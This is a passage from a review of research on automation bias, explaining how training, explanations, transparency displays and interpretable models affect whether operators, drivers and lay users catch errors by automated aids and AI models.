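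In a separate experiment, reported in *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had more success in reducing errors, and did so without teaching participants anything. Students who expected to answer for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors of both kinds. Among pilots, the researchers' attempt to impose accountability made no reliable difference, although those who already felt accountable checked more and made fewer errors. That last result is a correlation, and careful pilots may be more inclined to describe themselves as accountable.

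None of these lessons explained how the aid worked. They warned people about their own habits, and even a lesson aimed at the error prevented it only when there was a cue.

### An excuse for the machine

*The role of trust in automation reliance* (Dzindolet and colleagues, 2003) reports the clearest early case in which giving people information about an automated aid backfired. In three studies, students at Cameron University in Oklahoma looked at slides of the terrain at Fort Sill, a nearby army base, and decided whether each one contained a camouflaged soldier. An automated aid also indicated whether a soldier was present.

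According to *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), a review of research on explanation, the researchers set the aid to make either half or twice as many errors as participants had made in the first experiment. Students should therefore have relied on the better aid and mostly ignored the worse one. At first they considered the aid trustworthy, but after seeing it make mistakes they distrusted it, even when it performed better than they did.

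Some students read that the automated aid might report a soldier who was not there because the shading of a tree can take on a human shape. Students given this explanation trusted the aid more and relied on it more, even when this was unwarranted.

The explanation correctly described when the aid might err, so a student could in principle have used it to look harder at slides with shaded trees. But it gave no indication of how often the aid mistook shadows for soldiers. It would be equally true of an aid that mistook one shadow in a hundred and of an aid that mistook one in two, and a student deciding whether to rely on the aid mainly needs to know which of these she has.

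As an invented example, suppose students working alone misjudge 20 slides in 100, so the better aid misjudges 10 and the worse one 40. For simplicity, suppose also that students let the aid judge some share of the slides, chosen without regard to difficulty.

| Share of slides left to the aid | Errors with the better aid | Errors with the worse aid |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 20 |
| A quarter | 17.5 | 25 |
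| Half | 15 | 30 |

If the explanation raises students' reliance on the aid from a quarter to half, it prevents 2.5 errors with the better aid and adds 5 with the worse one. The same explanation corrects under-reliance in one group and produces over-reliance in the other, so a trainer who tested it only with the better aid would conclude that it worked.

Dzindolet's group proposed that people reacted so strongly to the mistakes because they expect machines to be nearly perfect, so errors stand out and are remembered. An explanation may work by making the error look like a limited problem instead of a sign that the whole device is broken. That inference is often sensible, since a known fault is better than an unknown one, but it is wrong when the known fault is very frequent.

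The experiment has two weaknesses as evidence that teaching understanding causes errors. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* describes the experiment's focus as trust and reliance, and people can rely on a system more without making more errors. The explanation was also only a sentence about tree shadows. Nobody learned how the aid processed an image, so the experiment doesn't show what a full structural lesson would have done. It does show that accurate information about why a system fails can make people rely on it more, whether or not they should.

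### Letting people see the aid fail

In *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids*, J. Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Dietrich Manzey (2008) had 24 participants supervise a simulated process with help from an aid that diagnosed faults. During training, some participants saw the aid make wrong diagnoses, while the others were only told that it could be wrong. Letting people experience errors was the opposite of Dzindolet's approach, which used an explanation that made errors easier to forgive.

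Complacency, or checking too little, is hard to measure when the operator can see everything on one screen. Bahner and colleagues therefore hid each reading until the participant clicked on it, which let them record what each person checked before accepting a diagnosis. People who had experienced failures during training checked more than people who had only been warned about them, but still not everything. Participants who made commission errors, meaning they followed a wrong diagnosis, tended to have checked the least. There were too few participants to estimate reliably how much the training reduced these errors.

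Manzey's group then ran a larger experiment, reported in *Misuse of automation* (Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, 2010). They recruited 88 engineering students to supervise the life support system of a simulated spacecraft. On the first day, the students spent about four hours learning the system, including how to identify and manage seven possible faults by hand. Only those who passed a test on the second day went on, so the participants who used the diagnostic aid understood the system well enough to diagnose its faults without it.

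During the experiment, the aid, AFIRA, proposed a diagnosis whenever a fault occurred and carried out the repair if the participant accepted it. To verify a diagnosis first, the participant had to click on tank levels, flow rates or history graphs, each of which stayed visible for ten seconds. Meanwhile, the participant had to record the carbon dioxide level every minute and click on an icon that appeared at random, about twice a minute. All participants had been told that AFIRA was highly but not perfectly reliable and that they should always check its diagnoses.

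AFIRA gave half the students a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. Then, after either 5 or 20 correct diagnoses, it gave every student a wrong one, and Reichenbach and colleagues counted how many followed it. Each of the four groups had 22 students.

| Followed the final wrong diagnosis | After 5 correct diagnoses | After 20 correct diagnoses | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| No earlier failure | 6 of 22 | 3 of 22 | 9 of 44 (20.4%) |
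| One earlier failure | 0 of 22 | 2 of 22 | 2 of 44 (4.5%) |

Being misled by the aid once seems to have made students less likely to follow its wrong advice, which a warning alone had not done. About a fifth of the students who had only been told to check followed the wrong advice, compared with fewer than one in twenty of those the aid had already misled.

There were only eleven errors in all, however, and if the split had been eight to three instead of nine to two, the difference would not have been statistically reliable. The two middle columns show that after 5 correct diagnoses, students with an earlier failure made no errors and the others made six, but after 20 the counts were two and three. The benefit may have faded, or the change may be due to chance.

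In the long sessions, students who had met an early failure checked 97.4% of the readings needed to verify a diagnosis, and the others checked 92.0%. This gap persisted through all four half-hour blocks, so Reichenbach and colleagues thought the effect on behaviour lasted. Trust in AFIRA fell sharply after the first failure, then recovered slowly over about 20 correct diagnoses. A trainer relying on these students' reported trust would have thought the lesson was wearing off while they were still checking nearly everything.

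The students who experienced the early failure did not take reliably longer to accept or reject a diagnosis, so the extra checking took little time. The published results count only the wrong advice that people followed, so it is unknown whether these students also rejected more of the correct diagnoses. A lesson that makes people suspicious could plausibly lead to under-reliance, as seeing errors did for Dzindolet's students.

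### Looking at the evidence and missing it

Of the eleven students who followed the wrong diagnosis, five had opened every reading they needed to reject it, and six had not. In three earlier studies by Manzey's group, between 20% and 75% of participants followed a wrong diagnosis, and up to half of those people had first looked at all the information they needed.

Reichenbach and colleagues stopped the simulation as soon as each student decided, and asked what the readings had shown. Of the five students who followed the wrong diagnosis, four could not answer correctly. Three reported a normal nitrogen flow when it had been much lower, and the fourth had looked at two readings but could not recall how they compared. The fifth student knew that the evidence contradicted the aid but had no clear reason for following it anyway. Among the 77 students who caught the wrong diagnosis, only four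 could not recall their readings.

Reichenbach and colleagues interpret this as looking without seeing, in which people carry out a check but stop processing the information. However, the questions were asked after the decision, and someone who had just accepted a diagnosis might fill in a reading to match it, as the pilots filled in signs of an engine fire. Under either explanation, the student accepted the diagnosis even though the number contradicting it was on the screen.

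These errors are hard to blame on ignorance of the process, because all five had passed a test of diagnosing the faults without help. Teaching them more about nitrogen valves would probably have made no difference, since they already knew what a low flow meant but had failed to register that the flow was low.

### Attention as the common cause

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed research on monitoring tasks and decision aids in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* and proposed a general explanation for such results. They argued that attention is central to both complacency and automation bias. Researchers had mostly treated complacency as a problem of attention and automation bias as a problem of judgement.

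Their account begins with a person's tendency to be complacent, which depends partly on her attitudes to technology and partly on the system, and is stronger when the system is reliable and consistent. Whether the tendency affects her behaviour depends on the situation, above all on how much else she has to do. When she has other work, she shifts attention away from the automated task. She may then stop sampling the raw information, or keep sampling it but process it superficially. Either way, she loses track of what the system is doing. Nothing bad happens as long as the automation works, so the habit grows stronger. When the automation fails, she makes an omission or commission error, and if she notices, her trust falls and she starts to look more carefully.

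There is good evidence that competing work makes people worse at detecting automation failures. Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh (1993) had people steer, manage fuel and watch over an automated engine monitor at the same time. People detected about 33% of the monitor's failures when its reliability stayed constant, compared with 82% when its reliability kept changing. When they only had to watch the monitor, they detected failures very well. They understood the task equally well whether or not they had other work, but they had less attention to spare for it when they also had to steer and manage fuel.

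Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that complacency and automation bias affect both experts and novices, that practice does not cure complacency, and that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. The last claim is fair if "prevent" means "eliminate", but training can still reduce errors. Instruction about the bias reduced commission errors among Skitka's students, and experiencing a single automation failure apparently reduced them among Manzey's.

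This account implies that knowledge helps a user only once she has attended to the relevant evidence. An expert who glances at a gauge without taking in the number is no better off than a beginner. Knowledge may also affect how much attention she gives. If a lesson convinces her that the aid is competent, she has a reason to attend to other things, and while the aid works, her experience will keep confirming that choice. Parasuraman and Manzey's review did not test this whole sequence, but the experiments make each step plausible.

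These errors may not be failures of attention. Alberdi and colleagues (2009), who studied why people miss things when they use computerised alerting tools, argue that people often blame complacency for errors that result from a complex process of deciding under uncertainty. How someone uses a computer's help depends on the particular case, her own skill and the design of the tool. Neville Moray had argued some years earlier that researchers can call an operator complacent only if they know how often an ideal operator would have looked.

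Suppose fully checking an aid's diagnosis takes 20 seconds, and accepting a wrong diagnosis adds five minutes of work. Checking then saves time on average only if the aid is wrong more than once in 15 times. If the aid is wrong once in 6 times, skipping the check saves 20 seconds but adds an average of 50 seconds of later work. If it is wrong once in 21 times, skipping the check adds only about 14 seconds, so a user who knew the failure rate would stop checking and follow every wrong diagnosis. A less informed user who always checked would catch the errors but spend more time overall. In this case, better knowledge of the system leads to more errors, even though the knowledgeable user is making the right choice.

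The calculation changes if a wrong diagnosis can kill the crew, which is why pilots have orders to check instead of deciding for themselves whether it is worth the effort. This reasoning also can't explain the students who spent time checking and gained nothing. But it is a reason to ask, whenever informed users make more errors with a system, how much harm those errors did and what the users gained by checking less.

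Attention and understanding are also harder to separate in a cockpit than in Manzey's spacecraft study, where everyone had passed the same test. In *Pilots' Monitoring Strategies and Performance on Automated Flight Decks*, Sarter, Randall Mumaw and Christopher Wickens (2007) tracked the eyes of 20 Boeing 747-400 pilots on a simulated flight. The pilots often failed to notice when the automation changed mode. At other times they looked at the mode display but did not work out what it meant for the aircraft. Sarter and colleagues put this down partly to displays that made the automation hard to follow and partly to gaps in what the pilots knew about the modes. A pilot who doesn't know that a mode will ignore an altitude limit has little reason to look at its name for long, even if he scans the panel carefully.

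## Reasoning displays for operators and instruction for drivers, 2010 to 2026

Training can correct a pilot's wrong idea about a mode, and so can a display that shows what the automation is about to do, why, and sometimes how likely it is to be right. Researchers call this transparency and have tested it mainly on people who supervise robots and drones.

A lesson explains a system once, and the operator then has to remember the explanation and notice when it applies. Many of Sarter and Woods's pilots failed to do this. A transparency display explains a single recommendation just when the operator must accept or reject it. She doesn't have to remember a lesson, but she has more to read when she may be busy.

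In 2014, Jessie Chen and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory proposed a widely used three-level scheme for what an automated agent shows its operator. The first level shows the agent's goals and planned actions, the second adds its reasoning, and the third adds the predicted outcome of following its advice.

### A convoy and its route planner

Wright, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Agent Reasoning Transparency*, tested how much of an agent's reasoning an operator should see. Participants guided a simulated convoy of three vehicles through a city with help from a route-planning agent called RoboLeader. On each of three missions, RoboLeader suggested six route changes, two of them wrong. Participants accepted or rejected each suggestion while also watching camera feeds for hostile targets and reading messages from a commander, some of which showed that a suggestion was wrong. Before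 starting, they trained for about an hour and a half and had to score 90% on a test of their tasks.

Wright and colleagues randomly assigned 60 people to three groups of 20. The first group saw only the suggestion. The second also saw the reason for it, such as dense fog in the area. The third saw both, plus how many hours old the report was. A second experiment with another 60 people used the same three levels but gave everyone more information about the surroundings. The map showed possible dangers on the suggested route as well as the current one, and RoboLeader's reasons covered both routes and how it had weighed them.

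| Average per person | No reason | Reason | Reason and age of report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: wrong suggestions accepted, of 6 | 3.25 | 1.14 | 2.65 |
| Experiment 1: right suggestions rejected, of 12 | 0.75 | 0.93 | 0.34 |
| Experiment 1: correct decisions, of 18 | 14.1 | 15.9 | 14.7 |
| Experiment 2: wrong suggestions accepted, of 6 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.50 |
| Experiment 2: right suggestions rejected, of 12 | 3.75 | 3.80 | 3.10 |
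| Experiment 2: correct decisions, of 18 | 13.2 | 13.3 | 13.4 |

(The published figures for the first experiment do not quite add up to 18.)

In the first experiment, over-reliance fell at the middle level and rose again at the highest. People who saw no reason accepted 54% of the wrong suggestions, about the same as if they had tossed a coin. Those who saw a reason accepted 19%, and those who also saw the age of the report accepted 44%. Both the fall and the rise are statistically reliable, but people within each group varied a lot. Eight people accepted all six wrong suggestions, six of them in the group without reasons, and even at the highest level six of the 20 accepted none. Correct decisions were also most frequent at the middle level, but the drop from 15.9 to 14.7 at the highest level is small enough to be chance.

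The highest level added only the age of the report, so the trouble may have come from that item and not from the amount of information. An operator who reads that a report of fog is four hours old has to guess whether the fog has lifted. Wright and colleagues also suspect that ambiguity was the problem. The results therefore don't establish that operators should see a moderate amount of reasoning.

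The commander's questions during the missions are rare evidence of what people understood while they were making these errors. The group at the highest level scored better than the middle group on questions about what was around them (3.9 against 0.1) and about what would happen to the convoy next (8.1 against 3.4). Scores on the questions about the future rose reliably across the three levels. So people who saw the age of each report predicted their situation better, yet they accepted more than twice as many wrong suggestions as people who saw only the reason. Since Wright and colleagues formed the groups at random, the extra information probably caused both changes. But the questions were about the convoy's situation, and didn't test whether people could tell when RoboLeader would be wrong.

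When people saw a reason for a suggestion, they accepted about two-thirds fewer wrong suggestions, but their answers about what events meant for their decisions did not reliably improve. The map already had an icon for each event on the current route, so the reason mostly repeated what people could see. It may have helped by naming the event and so reminding people to compare it with the commander's latest message.

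### Overloaded or too comfortable

Wright and colleagues call accepting wrong suggestions complacent behaviour, but someone can also accept a wrong suggestion after checking it carefully and misjudging it. To distinguish the two, the researchers examined participants' eye movements. In *The Effect Of Agent Reasoning Transparency On Complacent Behavior* (2017), they conclude that participants who saw no reasons were probably complacent, while those at the highest level of transparency were more likely overwhelmed and unable to combine the information.

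Other results from the same experiment make me-too explanations such as simple overload hard to accept in full.

People at the highest level did not report a higher workload than the other groups. They noticed more of their surroundings than the middle group and trusted RoboLeader more, scoring 62 against 54 on a scale from 12 to 84. This pattern looks less like overload than like people leaving the routing to RoboLeader and turning to their other work, much as Parasuraman and Manzey's account of attention would predict. Wright and colleagues also consider this possibility, suggesting that the better awareness came from neglecting other duties. The remedy depends on the explanation, since giving operators less to read would help if they were overwhelmed, but comfortable operators need a reason to check the routing.

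In the second experiment, over-reliance rose again at the highest level of reasoning, but the rise was too small to be reliable. The level of reasoning made no clear difference to wrong suggestions accepted, right suggestions rejected or correct decisions. Results differed more between the two experiments. When RoboLeader gave no reasons, people with the fuller map accepted 17% of wrong suggestions, compared with 54% in the other experiment, but rejected 31% of right ones, compared with 6%. They were much less over-reliant but still made slightly more errors in total, because RoboLeader was right twice as often as it was wrong. The same shift would have reduced total errors if RoboLeader had been right less than about 60% of the time.

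When RoboLeader gave no reasons, people with the fuller map also scored higher on questions about what events meant for their decisions, averaging 14.8 against 10.9. But the drop in correct decisions was statistically reliable only among people who saw reasons without the age of the report, and their understanding had hardly changed, so this is not a clear case of better understanding going with more errors. Wright and colleagues also ran the experiments separately, so the people in them may have differed in other ways.

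### Better use of good advice

Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024), in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, tested a richer display on a simpler task. In each mission, each of 131 undergraduates had 25 seconds to choose the better of two uncrewed vehicles based on travel time, fuel use and how easily others could spot the vehicle. A decision aid called the Recommender suggested one vehicle and was right 75% of the time. Each student completed 100 missions with a sparse display and 100 with a more transparent one, and learned after each mission whether the Recommender had been right.

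The transparent display used bar graphs to show how the Recommender had scored each vehicle, with a symbol for every factor it had included, such as rain. If the Recommender had left out the rain, the rain symbol appeared on the map but not on the graph. If it had miscalculated the effect of the rain, the number on the graph was wrong. A student could find either mistake by comparing the graph with the map.

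The table converts the students' average rates into errors per 100 missions.

| | Sparse display | Transparent display |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected right advice | 10.5 | 6.75 |
| Accepted wrong advice | 7.0 | 6.75 |
| Total errors | 17.5 | 13.5 |

Total errors fell by nearly a quarter, almost entirely because students rejected the Recommender's correct advice less often. They accepted about as much wrong advice as before, even though the screen now showed the evidence against it. They also decided about a second faster, trusted the Recommender more and were more inclined to agree with it. The display seems to have reassured students when the Recommender was right without helping them notice when it was wrong.

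In 20 practice missions without the Recommender, students chose correctly about 83% of the time, more often than the Recommender did. Their accuracy was no better with the sparse display, but it rose to about 86% with the transparent display.

Half of the students also saw how confident the Recommender was. They learned in training that "highly confident" meant a 90% chance of being right and "somewhat confident" a 60% chance. Students used these labels. When the Recommender was highly confident, they accepted right advice more often (91% against 87%) but rejected wrong advice less often (64% against 74%). Overall, they were no more accurate than students who saw no labels.

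Students may have had little to gain. The averages imply that they made about 6 errors in every 50 highly confident missions, compared with 5 if they had accepted every recommendation. In the other 50 they made about 9, roughly as many as they would have made working alone at their practice accuracy.

An earlier experiment by McGuirl and Sarter (2006), which Tatasciore and colleagues describe, had a better result. Pilots deciding how to respond to ice on their aircraft showed less automation bias when they saw the aid's current confidence than when they knew only its overall reliability. Low-confidence advice was right only 25% of the time, so a pilot who always did the opposite would usually have been correct. Some pilots did this, and therefore also rejected low-confidence advice that was right. A confidence label is most useful when it changes what the operator should do, and at 60% the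 advice was still more likely to be right than wrong.

### What the transparency studies add up to

Early research on transparency came largely from one circle of researchers. Chen co-wrote nearly all the experimental papers listed in an early survey of the field by DST Group, Australia's defence research organisation, so later work from other laboratories is important. According to Tatasciore and colleagues, reviews from 2020 and 2022 and a 2023 meta-analysis, which pooled the results of many experiments, link transparency to more accurate use of automation, without slower decisions or a heavier workload. Studies of professionals in more realistic settings, including nuclear plant control and ship navigation, have also generally found better performance with transparency.

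On balance, the evidence suggests that showing operators an agent's reasoning reduces their errors overall, but much less clearly that it helps them catch wrong advice. In Wright's first experiment, operators caught wrong advice much better when they were shown a reason, while in Tatasciore's they did no better. In a 2021 experiment by Bhaskara and others, people rejected less wrong advice and became worse at telling good advice from bad.

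How often people expect the aid to fail may explain some of the disagreement. In a 2023 experiment by Gegoff and others, participants knew before each block of missions how reliable the aid would be. Transparency helped them reject wrong advice when they expected a less reliable aid, but not when they expected a reliable one. This fits Moray's argument that it makes sense to check an aid more often when it fails more often. A display may therefore help least with the rare errors of a very reliable system.

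### Signallers who left the automation alone

The two sets of experiments also found different relationships between trust and errors. In Wright's first experiment, the group that made the most correct decisions trusted the agent least, while Tatasciore's students trusted the aid more when they made fewer errors. Knowing that a lesson or display raises trust is therefore not enough to predict how it will affect errors.

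This matters for the best-known field evidence that understanding and trust go together.

*Understanding Is Key* is a study of 21 British railway signallers, all with at least five years' experience of Automated Route Setting. This system sets routes for trains from the timetable and decides which late train should go first. Signallers watch it and step in when they think it will make a poor choice. A researcher sat with signallers for 90 minutes at a time and recorded their activity every five seconds, then asked them to fill in a questionnaire.

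Signallers spent on average 48% of their time just monitoring and 9% intervening, but they differed greatly from one another, even at the same workstation and time of day. The researchers compared behaviour with questionnaire answers for 19 of them. Those who intervened least were more likely than those who intervened most to agree that they understood how the system worked and why it made its decisions, and that they trusted it. Signallers who spent more time on things other than signalling, such as chatting or reading, were more likely to find the system easy to understand. The researchers saw a possible risk of complacency in this.

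The evidence is thin. The comparison on intervention involved eight signallers at one end and five at the other. Nine of the 57 comparisons between 19 statements and three kinds of behaviour looked reliable, and about three would be expected to by chance. The overall pattern is probably real, but any single result might be due to chance.

The questionnaire also measured how well signallers felt they understood the system, but did not test their understanding. Responses to one item suggest that felt and actual understanding may differ. Signallers who intervened less were more likely to agree that the system "gives explicit information on its intended actions", although it does not show which route it will set next. They may have agreed with favourable statements partly because they liked the system.

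The study did not record errors or whether each intervention helped, so even with a proper test of understanding it could not have shown whether signallers who understood more made more errors. If one signaller steps in ten times in an hour and another only twice, the second may know that the system would have handled the other eight cases correctly, or may have let eight trains run late. Either way, the second signaller would be counted as showing low intervention and high trust. The direction of cause is also unclear, because a signaller who rarely steps in sees few of his expectations tested and may feel that he understands the system for that reason.

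### Drivers who saw the obstacle

Partly automated cars can steer and keep their distance from the car ahead, but the driver has to watch the road and take over when the system can't handle a situation. Unlike signallers, most drivers get little training. Miller (2022), in *Simulated Extreme Experiential Training for Engaging Automation with*, cites an earlier case in which some drivers unfamiliar with antilock brakes were surprised by how the brakes behaved and inadvertently defeated them, which caused or worsened crashes.

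Trent Victor and colleagues (2018), in *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, tested how far paying attention and being told about the system's limits would protect drivers in three test-track experiments. Drivers supervised a car whose automation worked very reliably for about 30 minutes. Then the car in front moved out of the lane and revealed a stationary object, either a car or a garbage bag, which the automation would not avoid.

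Reminders kept drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, but 21 of 76 drivers (28%) still crashed while looking at the object. Explicit instructions about the system's limits and the driver's duty to supervise did not prevent these crashes. Victor and colleagues concluded that drivers must look at a threat and also understand that they need to act.

These drivers differ from the students in Manzey's laboratory who looked at a reading and failed to take it in. A driver heading for a stationary car presumably knows that it is there, but she is wrong about who will deal with it. Before the drive she was correctly told that the system had limits, but half an hour of faultless driving gave her a reason to expect the system to brake or steer in time.

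The result is a reason not to rely on instruction, but it is not evidence that instruction causes crashes. We can't infer from the 28% figure alone how many drivers would have crashed if they hadn't been told about the limits. Drivers may also be more passive on a test track than on a public road, because they may assume that the experimenters would keep them safe.

If drivers fail because they expect the car to act, a list of its weaknesses may be the wrong thing to teach. DeGuzman and Donmez (2022) compared training on a system's limitations with training on the driver's responsibility, and gave their conclusion in the title, *Drivers don't need to learn all ADAS limitations* (ADAS are advanced driver assistance systems). A practical argument for this view is that drivers who treat every hazard as theirs to deal with can brake without working out whether the car would, while drivers who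 rely on a list have to remember it and match the scene ahead to an item within a few seconds.

A driver who follows the simpler rule and never expects help from the system may override it when it is acting correctly, as some drivers did with antilock brakes. Knowing the system's limits should also help a driver decide when to switch it on. The two kinds of training may therefore suit different decisions, with knowledge of the limits more useful before there is any danger and the simpler rule more useful in the last seconds before a crash.

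Miller proposes a third approach, in which drivers experience a system's failures in a simulator. One group would train only in routine conditions, while another would also encounter ice, fog, pedestrians, false alarms and hazards that the system misses. About a month later, both groups would drive through routine and extreme situations, some of them new. Miller would test how well each driver's mental model matched the system, ask about trust, and record how they drove. Few studies have measured all three in the same people, but Miller described only a plan and reported no results.

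If drivers who trained on ice under this plan later crashed less, the reason could be that they had learned how the system behaves on ice or that they had practiced driving on it. A third group could face the same emergencies with the assistance switched off, which would give them the practice without teaching them where the system fails.

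## Interpretable models and explanations of AI advice, 2018 to 2026

Banks, hospitals and courts use machine learning models, which are programs that learn patterns from past cases and use them to predict outcomes such as whether a borrower will repay. Researchers call a model interpretable if people can easily understand how it reaches its predictions. A designer can build a simple model and show the user all of it, or use a complex model and explain each prediction. Designers hope that either approach will help people follow the good predictions and notice the bad ones.

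Few researchers had tested this hope on users before Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) ran the four experiments in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*. They recruited 3,800 people online and paid each a flat fee.

### Pricing apartments with the formula on view

Participants estimated what apartments on Manhattan's Upper West Side had sold for, with help from a model. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment, and everyone with a model saw the same predictions for the ordinary apartments. Only the presentation of the model differed. Some people saw a clear model, with its formula on the screen, and others saw a black box, with the formula hidden. Within each of these groups, half had a model that used only the number of bathrooms and the floor area, and half had one that used all eight facts, or features. The clear two-feature model was

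price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

Participants practiced on ten apartments with the real prices revealed, then went through twelve new ones. For each new apartment, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then estimated the price themselves. The gap between their guess and the model's prediction measures simulation accuracy, and the gap between the model's prediction and their own estimate measures how closely they followed the model.

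The last two apartments tested whether participants would catch the model's errors. Apartment 12, which the researchers had invented, had one bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet. The formula gives 1,050,000 + 726,000 − 260,000, or $1,516,000, which the screen rounded to $1.5 million. With one bathroom, the price would have been $816,000, so the model was adding $700,000 for two bathrooms that a one-bedroom apartment hardly needs. Participants who could see the formula could have worked this out, as the researchers had when they designed the apartment, so the formula did reveal part of the model's error boundary to anyone who looked for it.

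Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues made no advance prediction about whether the formula would help people correct this mistake, though they privately expected it would. The averages from the first experiment are from the 2021 version of their paper.

| | Clear, 2 features | Clear, 8 features | Black box, 2 features | Black box, 8 features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error in guessing the model's prediction | $132,000 | $261,000 | $206,000 | $239,000 |
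| Distance from the model, ordinary apartments | $155,000 | $164,000 | $144,000 | $151,000 |
| Error in estimating the real price, ordinary apartments | $233,000 | $248,000 | $232,000 | $234,000 |
| Estimate for apartment 12 (model: $1.5 million) | $1.48 million | $1.38 million | $1.36 million | $1.25 million |

On the ordinary apartments, all four groups did much better than people without a model, whose estimates were off by $331,000 on average. The four groups would have done even better by copying the model's estimates. Seeing the two-feature formula helped people predict the model's estimates but didn't make them follow the model more closely or price apartments more accurately.

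For apartment 12, people who saw a formula gave estimates about $125,000 closer to the model's inflated price than people who did not. The difference was statistically reliable, and it appeared again in a second experiment with 750 new people and prices scaled down to typical American levels. For apartment 11, a real one-bedroom with two bathrooms, people who saw a formula estimated the price less accurately, but the groups did not differ reliably in how far their estimates were from the model's prediction.

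The harm was therefore limited to one or two apartments in twelve, but it could still matter a lot in a job where mistakes on rare cases have the worst consequences.

### Predicting the model and catching its mistakes

The group with the clear two-feature model predicted the model best but corrected the model's worst mistake least. Of the results so far, this comes closest to showing that better understanding goes with more errors, because the researchers assigned people at random and measured both how accurately they predicted the model and how much they corrected its mistakes.

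People shown the clear eight-feature model were the worst of any group at predicting the model, so if understanding it were what stopped people from correcting it, they should have corrected it most. Instead, their average estimate for apartment 12 was slightly closer to the model's than either black-box group's was. This suggests that having a formula on the screen made people correct the model less, whether or not they could use the formula to predict it. But their average was only $20,000 above that of people with the two-feature black box, a gap too small to be conclusive.

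These results are also group averages. The main analyses don't show whether, among people looking at the same screen, those who predicted the model best were the worst at correcting it. The researchers have released their data, so others could check this. They would need to interpret the result carefully, because attentive people may be better at both tasks even if learning the formula makes each of them a little less likely to object to it.

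One detail suggests how understanding the model could itself lead to the error. People shown a black-box model tended to guess too low when they predicted its price for the unusual apartments, apparently because they assumed it would take the odd layout into account, which it did not. This low guess was still on the screen when they gave their own estimate and may have pulled that estimate down, so their mistake about the model may have helped them price the apartment.

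### Information overload, and another explanation

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues offered a two-part explanation. One part was anchoring, the pull of a number already on the screen. The other was information overload, in which people shown a lot of detail about the model failed to notice what was odd about the apartment.

Their third experiment, which they had designed for another purpose, gave them a clue. A thousand people priced all twelve apartments before they had heard of any model, and then saw the model and revised their estimates. The researchers calculated each person's weight of advice:

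weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| ÷ |model's prediction − first estimate|

Someone who first estimates $800,000, sees a prediction of $1 million and moves halfway to it, to $900,000, has a weight of advice of 0.5. On ordinary apartments, weight of advice was about the same whether people saw the simple formula or the eight-feature black box. This time, people who saw a formula corrected the model's mistake on apartment 12 about as well as everyone else. They had already looked closely at each apartment and made their own estimate before seeing the model's prediction.

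The fourth experiment was a direct test with 800 people and only the two-feature model. Participants were not asked to guess the model's predictions, so no guess could act as an anchor. For the unusual apartments, half the participants saw a red message about the strange combination of bedrooms and bathrooms, with a request to take it into account. A second invented apartment had three bathrooms in 350 square feet.

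| Average estimate | Formula, no message | Black box, no message | Formula and message | Black box and message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 726 square feet (model: $1.5 million) | $1.43 million | $1.32 million | $1.27 million | $1.27 million |
| 350 square feet (model: $1.1 million) | $1.03 million | $0.92 million | $0.89 million | $0.84 million |

Without the message, people who saw the formula were again about $110,000 closer to the model's price than people who did not, so anchoring on a guess cannot fully explain the gap. With the message, the gap vanished for one apartment. For the other, it shrank to $50,000 and was not statistically significant. People who saw the formula could evidently discount a bad prediction once the message drew their attention to the bathrooms.

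This is consistent with information overload, but the two-feature formula contains only three numbers. If the amount of detail were the problem, the eight-feature formula should have made people worse at correcting the model's mistakes, yet the researchers report that the number of features had no strong effect on this. People with the clear eight-feature model did worst at predicting the model's output and at pricing ordinary apartments. This is good evidence that the longer formula confused people, but it doesn't explain why people with the shorter one accepted the $1.5 million price.

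People may instead have adopted the formula as their own view of what apartments are worth. A small preliminary experiment offers some evidence for this. Participants priced each apartment before seeing the model's prediction for it, and those who had seen the two-feature formula on earlier apartments gave prices closer to the model's. They seem to have learned that a bathroom is worth $350,000. Someone who believes that won't find the price of apartment 12 strange, however carefully she looks.

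The third and fourth experiments can't separate this explanation from overload. People who price every apartment before seeing the formula cannot have adopted its values, and a red warning should make people doubt a belief they took from the formula as well as catch the attention of people distracted by it. The researchers list as a limitation that they did not track anyone's gaze or ask people to think aloud. The difference matters for whether understanding the model causes the errors. Under overload, the formula causes them by distracting people. If people instead adopt the formula as their own view, learning how the model works causes the errors, because they learn its mistakes along with the rest.

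### More agreement with right and wrong advice

The models most people encounter at work are too complex to show as a formula, so researchers have mostly studied explanations of single predictions. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) noted that in every earlier study that had found a benefit from explanations, the AI alone was more accurate than both the person alone and the best human-AI team. A person can then improve just by agreeing with the AI more often, so these studies did not show that explanations helped anyone judge the advice.

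Bansal's group therefore used three sets of tasks on which the AI was about as accurate as people. People working with the AI were more accurate than either people or the AI alone, but adding explanations did not improve accuracy further. The explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation whether it was right or wrong. Dzindolet's explanation about tree shadows had a similar effect in 2003 on people's reliance on a much cruder aid.

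Accepting more advice after reading an explanation can be reasonable, though. If the explanation contains something true that the person had not considered, she ought to change her mind, even though the advice will sometimes be wrong. To show that she relied on it too much, and didn't just accept advice that happened to be wrong, a researcher has to know how far she should have moved. Suppose a doctor thinks there is a 30% chance that a patient has an infection. A test that is right 80% of the time, for infected and healthy patients alike, comes back positive. By Bayes' rule, she should now put the chance at about 63%. If she puts it at 85%, she has relied on the test too much, even if the patient turns out to be infected.

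*On Interpretability and Overreliance* (Skirzynski, Glassman and Ustun, 2024) compared how people used a black box and interpretable models with how a rational person would use the same information, given their prior beliefs. It found that interpretable models can lead people to rely on them more than is rational. The amount of overreliance varied between models that experts would consider equally interpretable.

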